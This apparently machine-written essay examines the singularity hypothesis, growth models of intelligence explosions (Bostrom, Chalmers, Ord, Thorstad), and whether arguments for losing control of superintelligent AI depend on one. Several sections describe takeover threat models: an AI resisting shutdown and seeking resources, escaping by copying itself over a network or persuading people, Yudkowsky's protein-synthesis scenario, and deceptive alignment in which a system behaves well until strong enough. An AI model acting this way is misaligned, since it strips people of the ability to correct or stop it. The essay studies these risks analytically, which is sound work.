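# The singularity hypothesis and whether arguments for losing control of superintelligent AI need it

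## The singularity hypothesis and the growth it predicts

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will become able to improve AI, and that the improved systems will be better at making the next improvement. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, would cause a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability, called an intelligence explosion, that lasts long enough to break the continuity of human history. The result would be superintelligence, an AI system or group of systems that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known argument that humans will lose control of AI starts from this hypothesis, so it matters how much growth the hypothesis requires and what has to grow.

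### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often dated to 1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Despite that condition, Good wanted the machine built soon, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

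In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the argument repeats. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something better than the best machine people can design. But people designed this machine, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that. The result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but the argument leaves open how large each step is and how long it takes. If each step is half the size of the one before, intelligence can keep rising forever, yet the total gain will always be less than twice the first step.

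Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, later introduced the name "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. He spread it widely with another in 1993, in which he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI for 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007), sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, which an entry on the forum LessWrong matches to their founders: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon past which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). The mild forms of these ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky observed that the strong forms tend to conflict. If progress is smooth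 enough to date events decades ahead, there is little room for an unpredictable future or a sudden break from the trend.

Chalmers finds a similar range of meanings. In the loosest sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strictest, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses a sense between these, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. The idea of an intelligence explosion is still in use, but AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, reports that the alignment community (the people who work on making AI systems do what humans intend) no longer uses the word "singularity" much.

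### The three parts of the hypothesis

David Thorstad (2024) gives one of the clearest statements of the singularity hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, although he rejects it and thinks its growth assumptions lack support. He borrows a scheme from Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Under this scheme, any singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity and predicts that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

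In the version of the hypothesis that descends from Good, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. This assumes that general intelligence exists and that people and machines can be meaningfully compared on it. Thorstad grants both assumptions for the sake of argument.

The growth has to be sustained as well as fast. World population shows that accelerating growth can stop short of a discontinuity. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and economic models suggest that growth was exponential or even faster for much of the century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the trend and found that, if it continued, population would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

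Advocates imagine that the discontinuity would produce machines that could upload human minds into computers if things go well, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant if they go badly. No one knows how much intelligence this would take, but the proposed thresholds are high. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

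### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" growth can mean that the number of units added each year increases (absolute growth) or that the percentage added each year increases (relative growth). The hypothesis is much stronger in the relative sense. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, and a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense.

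The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that covers the usual cases at once:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, t is time, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. With r = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear. With r = 1, progress is proportional to capability and growth is exponential. With any r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate then keeps rising, so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, and the hyperbola uses r = 2.

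| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

For the first few years, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the columns apart. The hyperbola doubles at year 5, again at year 7.5 and again at year 8.75, each doubling taking half as long as the last. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a mechanism with this pattern in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within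 four years.

Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about twenty. He concludes from such figures that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and most authors have modelled something faster, though Chalmers assumes only exponential growth. Thorstad's conclusion is fair for the 2% rate but less obvious for the two-year doubling, because a thousandfold rise within one working lifetime could well change the course of history, depending on what is being multiplied.

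Nobody in the debate needs growth to become infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond human level, from an intelligence singularity, infinite intelligence in finite time. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes growth will become infinite. A hyperbola can describe a process well for a while and then fail as the process nears some limit. If that limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, the hyperbola will have been accurate for most of the rise.

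He also points out that a rising percentage growth rate is necessary for hyperbolic growth but not sufficient. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential, and under the equation above it would have to be hyperbolic. But if the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

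The gap between the two widens once each round of the feedback loop takes time. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do anything. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity by any given date, however large those amounts are. Solomonoff's mechanism reaches infinity only because the duration of its rounds shrinks towards zero. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds can do this. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would go from exponential at human speed to a much steeper exponential at machine speed, with a faster-than-exponential stretch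 in between and a plateau at the end. This growth could still satisfy the hypothesis if the steep part lasted long enough.

### Bostrom's model, worked through

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the hyperbolic case in a box in chapter 4 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

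Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that people at first supply nearly all the effort, at a constant level c, and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce this steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall in proportion as the system's intelligence I rises, so it must equal 1/I. Dividing effort by recalcitrance then gives dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth with c = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.039 per month.

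Then comes what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone outside it. Set I = 1 at that moment. The outside effort is still c, the system's own effort is cI, and the total is c(1 + I). Dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I gives

dI/dt = cI(1 + I)

Bostrom prints this as (c + I)I, which is the same equation with intelligence measured in other units. In his units the crossover falls at I = c. Starting from I = 1 at month 0, the solution is

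I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

The curve goes to infinity at t = 18, where the denominator reaches zero. Before then, intelligence doubles at about 7.5 months, passes ten times its starting level at 15.5 months and a hundred times at 17.7, and reaches a thousand times a week later.

These results agree with the box's figures of 7.5 months for the doubling and 18 for the singularity, but its figure of 17.9 months for the thousandfold rise is slightly too low. The equation gives a thousandfold rise at 17.97 months and only about a 260-fold rise at 17.9. Bostrom seems to have dropped the second decimal instead of rounding up. The difference is this large because growth is so steep near the asymptote.

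Almost all of the explosive growth comes from the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If the system's contribution to its own design still grows but recalcitrance stays at its crossover value of 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = c(1 + I). Intelligence then triples by month 18, and a thousandfold rise takes about thirteen and a half years. The system is still improving itself and growth is still exponential, but there is no longer an asymptote. Bostrom presents his scenarios as illustrations and says that recalcitrance must stop falling near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. He bases the assumption that it falls on the historical pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with progress in software. Thorstad disputes this reading of the record.

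A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades. Eighteen months is moderate, so this case is not extreme by his standards.

### A thousand times more of what

The figure of a thousand has so far had no unit, and chess ratings show how much the choice of unit matters. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A player whose odds are a thousand times better is therefore rated 1,200 points higher, roughly the difference between a club player at 1,600 and the world's best at 2,800. The champion is 1.75 times as good as the club player if we divide their ratings and a thousand times as good if we compare their odds, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

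The shape of a curve depends on the scale in the same way. Ord points out that researchers who call progress in computer chess linear are measuring it in Elo, and that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Two people can therefore agree on every game that every machine has played and still disagree about whether growth is accelerating. This matters for the singularity hypothesis, since acceleration is one of its three parts. But taking logarithms cannot change whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm.

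Even an infinite measurement can be harmless, though. For example, as a system's reliability approaches 100%, the average time it works before making an error grows towards infinity, even though the reliability itself rises by only a fraction of a percent. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, a widely used measure of an AI system's ability based on the length of the tasks it can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

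Hardware is no better as a unit for measuring intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence rose in proportion, computers became 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years. Anyone who accepts this would need to explain why a further thousandfold increase should bring godlike powers when the 33-million-fold increase did not. Speed has a clear meaning, in that a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But Chalmers does not count added speed alone as added intelligence, and Hutter notes that if an entire simulated society sped up uniformly, its members might notice nothing.

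So "a thousand times more intelligent" means little until someone names the scale and says what a system at that point on it could do. The comparison with the mouse uses no number, but it also can't be plotted on a graph.

### Four claims that are not the hypothesis

The singularity hypothesis is often presented alongside weaker claims, and evidence for one of them can be mistaken for evidence for the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis does entail some of these claims, such as that superintelligence is possible and that AI will at some point contribute to AI research, but both could be true without an intelligence explosion.

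The claim that human-level AI is near is about timing, and it does not imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems match human researchers in every field within five years, but each further gain takes more effort than the last, by enough to cancel the extra effort the machines supply. Human-level AI would have been near, but no explosion would follow. Thorstad's position allows for this outcome, since he grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth afterwards. Conversely, Chalmers took the argument for an explosion seriously even though he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

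Superintelligence might arrive without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are near the physical limits of information processing, which would leave plenty of room for machines to surpass them. But machines could improve at a steady 2% a year. After 350 years they would be a thousand times higher on whatever scale was used, and no generation would have seen a sudden change.

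Of the four, fast progress is the easiest to mistake for an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for half a century, but this was not an explosion because the percentage growth rate did not rise. Ord gives a purer case, in which AI makes research ten times faster in a single, permanent step. Each year then brings a decade's worth of progress, but the curve keeps its shape, so a straight line only becomes steeper. He adds that this could be dangerous in its own right.

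The remaining claim, that AI helps with AI research, is already true. AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and they help write the code for their successors. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review attempts to let language models improve themselves and find that most of these self-improvement loops level off quickly. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops gaining after a few rounds. Their review is a preprint, and most of the systems in it adjust their own prompts, memory or surrounding code, or make limited changes to their weights. It doesn't test what would happen if AI systems ran a company's whole research programme. Still, these loops show that AI can make real improvements that then level off.

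The same gap could remain even after people had left the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models an explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with computer hardware held fixed. The model starts once AI has fully automated research on AI software, and the paper gives a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it leaves a 40% chance that there would be no explosion even with AI doing all of the research.

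## The argument from an intelligence explosion to loss of control

An intelligence explosion is a claim about growth, and it leaves open who would be in charge afterwards. The best-known argument that people would not be comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It combines the singularity hypothesis with claims about what a superintelligence could do and what it would want:

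1. Once AI systems can improve AI, an intelligence explosion will quickly produce a superintelligence.
2. The project that gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its system will be able to form a singleton.
3. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most final goals would give it reason to gain resources and resist shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis).
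5. So, unless its makers take special precautions, humanity will lose control.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A world government or an AI system could be a singleton.

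Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans cannot stop or correct them. It can be local and brief, but losing control to a singleton would be global and probably permanent. Thorstad describes the argument as ending in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or something comparably bad and lasting. Step 5 is a weaker claim, since people could lose control and survive.

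The premises as listed do not quite imply step 5, because the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. Yudkowsky adds a further thesis, the complexity of value, which holds that human values have no short description. An instruction such as "make humans happy" would leave out most of what people care about, and a nearly complete description might be no better. He compares it to dialling nine-tenths of a phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. If he is right, a goal chosen without great care will almost certainly be wrong. He did think that programmers could, with difficulty, choose a system's goals and keep them stable while it improved itself. Language models trained on human writing can now describe human values in some detail, so a description is easier to obtain than it looked in 2013, although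 a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

### Two theses about goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by describing how such an agent could be built: if a system can work out which actions lead to the most paperclips, then having it take those actions produces an agent that makes paperclips, however intelligent the system is. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this notion of intelligence is too narrow. They think a system would need a broader kind to threaten humanity, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and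 that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might give up a pointless goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. The reply seems right about danger, because designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network takes planning and technical skill but no reflection on whether the goal is worth having.

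According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can lead to some of these. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as no other goal competed for its effort. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that human intentions, training and technical limits will shape the goals of future systems. Those goals will not be drawn at random from all possible goals, so a claim about most possible goals might not apply to them. One reply is that convergence depends on only a few features of a goal. Bostrom's case for self-preservation requires a goal that extends some way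 into the future, and a system that carries out long tasks for a company may well have one. This answers only part of the objection, since a task can also come with a deadline, a budget and an instruction to stop when asked. Bales and colleagues conclude that arguments about power-seeking would be better if they were based more on the particular goals that AI systems are likely to have.

### What the explosion adds

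Neither thesis depends on how quickly a system became capable, so arguments without an explosion need both theses too. Steps 1 and 2 use the explosion as the reason to expect a large capability gap, change too fast for people to react to, power concentrated in one system, and an urgent need to act now. Thorstad gives a similar list of what an argument without an explosion would have to replace, though he treats reaction time as part of the question of concentration.

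The gap matters because step 5 requires a system that can defeat human opposition and has a reason to. Bostrom credits a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers". Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an AI that improves itself until it can predict how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that people built through ordinary research, was predicting protein structures accurately by 2021. This doesn't refute the scenario, because designing a working molecular factory is far harder than predicting the shape of a natural protein. It does show that an ability Yudkowsky placed well into an explosion could arrive without one.

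A large gap can also open slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans gained that advantage over evolutionary time, but the slow pace did not protect the gorillas. Unlike humans, however, gorillas could not study the process or discuss how to respond.

Yudkowsky draws a separate conclusion from the speed of an explosion. If it is fast, he argues, strategies in which humans react to AI systems, restrain them or punish them are unlikely to work in the long run. He introduces the subject with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Some of these emerged only after a delay, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes, and the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. With the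 same multiplication but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the roughly fourteen doublings in Fermi's run would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI behaves like uranium, but in any feedback loop, shorter rounds can leave almost no time to intervene even if the gain per round stays the same.

Third, an intelligence explosion would concentrate power. In Yudkowsky's account, a project seven days ahead of its nearest rival could turn that lead into a technological gulf, and its AI could then shut down or restrict every competitor. Suppose two projects follow the curve in Bostrom's model of hyperbolic growth, one seven days behind the other. At the crossover, where the steep part of the curve begins, the leader is less than 2% ahead. When the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, the follower is at about a hundred times that level, so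 the leader is now about ten times ahead.

But step 2 needs more than the singularity hypothesis, because an explosion could also happen across many systems at once. Yudkowsky expects one project to get far ahead if projects are few, keep their research secret and build AI systems too different to share improvements. He contrasts this with a global takeoff, in which many similar systems trade improvements, those behind catch up and nobody forms a singleton. He leans towards the single project, mainly because he expects the returns on self-improvement to be very large.

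Step 4 also becomes less certain without a singleton. Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition applies to an agent with no serious rivals, and he says rivals of similar power complicate it in ways nobody fully understands. People could still lose control. Yudkowsky thinks a global takeoff would tend to exclude them, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

Unlike the other contributions, urgency bears on what people should do about step 5, which can be true without it. An article from the Oxford Martin School quotes Bostrom as saying "We may only ever get one shot at this". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, considers a century of technological progress within a few years and warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. These are reasons to finish preparing before an explosion starts,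 but they don't imply that it will start soon. Someone who expected one in 2150 could agree with both and still leave most of the work to later generations. The case for acting now therefore needs a separate claim about when an explosion will start or how long the preparations will take.

### The same superintelligence at three speeds

The speed premise is easier to judge if everything else stays fixed. Suppose the same superintelligence arrives over two days, two years or fifty years. Each time it starts at about human level, ends a thousand times higher on some agreed scale and has the same goal, which conflicts with human wishes. Yudkowsky recommends separating questions in this way because people otherwise switch from one claim to another without settling either. For example, someone says monitoring will prevent an explosion, then responds to doubts about the monitoring by saying an explosion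 is impossible anyway.

The table is based on steady exponential growth during the takeoff and a second project that follows the same path later. The last two columns show the leading project's advantage over the second when the leader's takeoff ends.

| Length of takeoff | Time per doubling | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | under 5 hours | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
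| Two years | about 10 weeks | 7% | 32-fold |
| Fifty years | about 5 years | 0.3% | 15% |

People would notice and understand little of a two-day takeoff. Engineers might see unusually heavy use of their computers, but the takeoff could be over in a weekend, and testing a new model properly takes longer than that. They could stop it only with arrangements already in place, such as an automatic cut-off or a person on duty with the authority to turn the machines off. The system would not be invincible at the end of the two days. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the fastest laboratories take 72 hours to deliver proteins, so the first ones would not have arrived, and the system would still be running on hardware that people own. It would have to protect itself over a network, for example by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to help. A two-day takeoff makes loss of control very likely if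 nobody has prepared, but a system with no network access might still be stoppable on the third day.

If an intelligence explosion took two years, everyone who followed AI would notice it. Their understanding would lag behind, because by the end of a five-month study the newest system would be about four times as capable as the one studied. Legislation might also come too late, since the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. Yudkowsky describes an intermediate scenario called "combustion", in which the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year, and he says people would have only "some chance to react".

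Companies and governments could still order a pause within two years, but whether they would keep to it depends partly on how far ahead the leading project is. A project with a year's lead could stop for six months and remain in front, but one with a week's lead would lose it in a week unless its rivals stopped too. Concentration makes a rogue system more powerful, but it also means that fewer people have to agree to a pause before that system exists, an effect the argument tends to leave out.

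Fifty years would give people time to notice problems, study them, pass laws, agree treaties and change their minds. Weaker systems would probably fail first, and researchers could learn from the failures. But the extra time might not reveal the system's goals. Bales and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once people deploy it. Decades of good behaviour would be weak evidence against this if the system had a reason to behave well until it was strong enough. By then, people might also have given it so much work that switching it off would do too much harm. Either could lead to a loss of control that did not depend on how fast the system had improved.

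*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a takeoff of days or even hours as critical to Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage. The case is strongest at that speed, but the two-year example suggests that the takeoff only has to be faster than people can understand the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. That may take hours for a company with a cut-off switch and years for a group of rival governments. Thorstad reports that Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff the most likely. Even a moderate takeoff, over months or years, could outpace legislation and treaties, though probably not every other response.

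### Three senses of "needed"

Whether loss of control "needs" an intelligence explosion depends on what "needs" means. An argument can need a premise to be valid, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A conclusion can need a premise to be credible, meaning that there is hardly any reason to believe the conclusion if the premise is false. A premise that only makes the conclusion more probable is not needed, although people often treat it as if it were.

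The argument above is invalid without the explosion. If step 1 is removed, nothing in the list implies that a superintelligence will exist, and step 2 loses its main support. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Betz (2017) includes the explosion in the conclusion itself. He reconstructs Bostrom's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility. Someone who thinks there will be no explosion can accept the first half of this thesis without being worried by it. But the argument's conclusion could still be true without step 1, and the argument might be repaired by adding a premise that an equally powerful system will arise in some other way.

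To explain the danger, Bales and colleagues ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why this could be catastrophic and why people would deploy such systems. The singularity hypothesis helps answer the second question, as one of several reasons to expect dangerously capable systems. Supercapability is what matters here, meaning ability far above the human level at the particular tasks that help an agent gain power. Bales and colleagues add that AI systems might also gain power through their numbers, or because people hand it to them. The argument is valid without an intelligence explosion, but its credibility depends on how strong the other reasons are for expecting dangerously capable systems.

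Probabilities make the difference between credibility and a mere increase in probability easier to see. Let E be an intelligence explosion and L a global loss of control. Then

P(L) = P(L | E) × P(E) + P(L | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion has a 20% chance of happening and would lead to loss of control half the time. If the chance of losing control without an explosion is 1%, the total is about 11%, and rejecting the singularity hypothesis lowers it to 1%. If the chance without an explosion is 30%, the total is 34%, and rejecting the hypothesis lowers it only to 30%. The explosion raises the probability in both cases, but the conclusion depends on it for credibility only in the first. Even then, a 1% chance of permanently losing control might deserve attention, because how small a risk people can ignore depends on the stakes.

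An explosion does not have to raise the probability of a bad outcome, either. Yudkowsky thinks that larger returns on self-improvement would make the future depend more on what people do beforehand, for better or worse. If a careful project reached an explosion first, its system might prevent others from building dangerous ones. P(L | E) could then be lower than P(L | not E), although anyone who believes step 5 and doubts that people will take the precautions should expect it to be higher.

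In the formula, the explosion comes first and may then lead to loss of control. Bales and colleagues point out that the order could also be reversed. People trying to build better AI might set off an explosion that produced a supercapable system with goals they did not intend. Alternatively, a system that already had such goals and was seeking power might improve itself because greater ability would serve those goals. In that case people would have lost control of at least one system before the explosion began, and they would still have lost it if the self-improvement soon levelled off. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would start an explosion this way, since a system that could not control the goals of its improved successor might see self-improvement as a risk. Even if he is right, people could still start one, and companies and armed forces have strong incentives to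 keep making their systems more capable.

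## The philosophical case for an explosion and the objections to it

The argument that humans may lose control of superintelligent AI starts from the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will quickly produce a superintelligence. Chalmers and Bostrom wrote the best-known philosophical defences of this claim, and Thorstad's paper replies to both in detail. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, so the dispute is mostly about what happens after that, particularly whether each improvement makes the next one come faster or slower.

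### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of people who predict an explosion. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

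Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Anyone who considers it must live where evolution produced intelligence, even if that outcome was extraordinarily unlikely. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers decided to rely mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

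Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation alone is not extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If the first human-level AI came from a method that was not extendible, it could still help people find one that was.

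The explosion comes in premise 3. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, which Chalmers writes as δ. If every system in the sequence can create a successor at least δ better than itself, enough repetitions will lead to AI++. Chalmers bases this ability on the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever systems become more intelligent, their ability to design other intelligent systems rises in proportion. If δ is 10% and superintelligence is a hundred times the human level, 49 generations are enough. With diminishing returns, the gains might instead be 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the endless sequence would add only about 21% in total.

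None of this establishes how long a generation takes, so Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The timescale matters to his conclusion, which the economist Robin Hanson thought was too weak to be interesting, partly because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that at that rate scores would rise 90 points in three hundred years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

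The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that δ is a fixed minimum, so the gains in his argument cannot shrink below it. His logic is right, but that minimum depends on the proportionality thesis, so the question becomes whether the thesis is true. Chalmers thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

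A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied Good's argument in a way that shows why the thesis matters. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain might bring diminishing returns in any case. AI isn't limited to the capacity of a human brain, so it may avoid the second problem. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't show that an explosion will happen.

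### What could stop it

Chalmers also restates the argument without the concept of general intelligence. This version requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. This avoids a dispute about whether intelligence is one thing, but the argument would then fail if AI systems became ever better programmers without becoming much better at science, warfare or making peace. Bales and colleagues apply the same version to current technology, with the design and training of neural networks as the ability that amplifies itself.

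Even systems with the necessary abilities might not use them. Chalmers divides the possible obstacles, which he calls defeaters, into situational ones, such as wars, accidents and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or AI systems decide against building successors or prevent others from doing so. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

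Bales and colleagues find neither kind very reassuring. A disaster severe enough to end technological progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself. And without a worldwide body able to enforce a ban, they expect refusals to build such systems to be local and temporary. This gives reason to doubt that a pause would last forever, but even a temporary one could give people time to prepare.

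### Bostrom's two quantities

In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement equals design effort ("optimization power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"). He expects effort to rise, first because promising systems attract money and researchers, and later because the systems do more of the work themselves. He expects difficulty to stay level or fall.

Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for low recalcitrance. Three describe improvements that could well happen. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, give a system more to read (Bostrom's example is the Library of Congress), or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. The other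 two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that progress might speed up once a system is good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the singularity hypothesis without new evidence.

One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, objects that extra reading and hardware are one-off gains, which developers will probably have used up by the time a system reaches human level. The history of language models supports this, since developers had trained them on much of the public internet while they were still far below human level at many tasks. If these gains are used up by then, most of Bostrom's case depends on how fast optimization power rises.

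The equation gives a very different result if recalcitrance rises. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, supposes that recalcitrance and the effort going into a system both increase in a straight line with its intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I grows, the constants b and d matter less and less, and the right-hand side approaches the constant a/c. Growth in intelligence therefore becomes nearly linear, even though the system puts more and more effort into improving itself.

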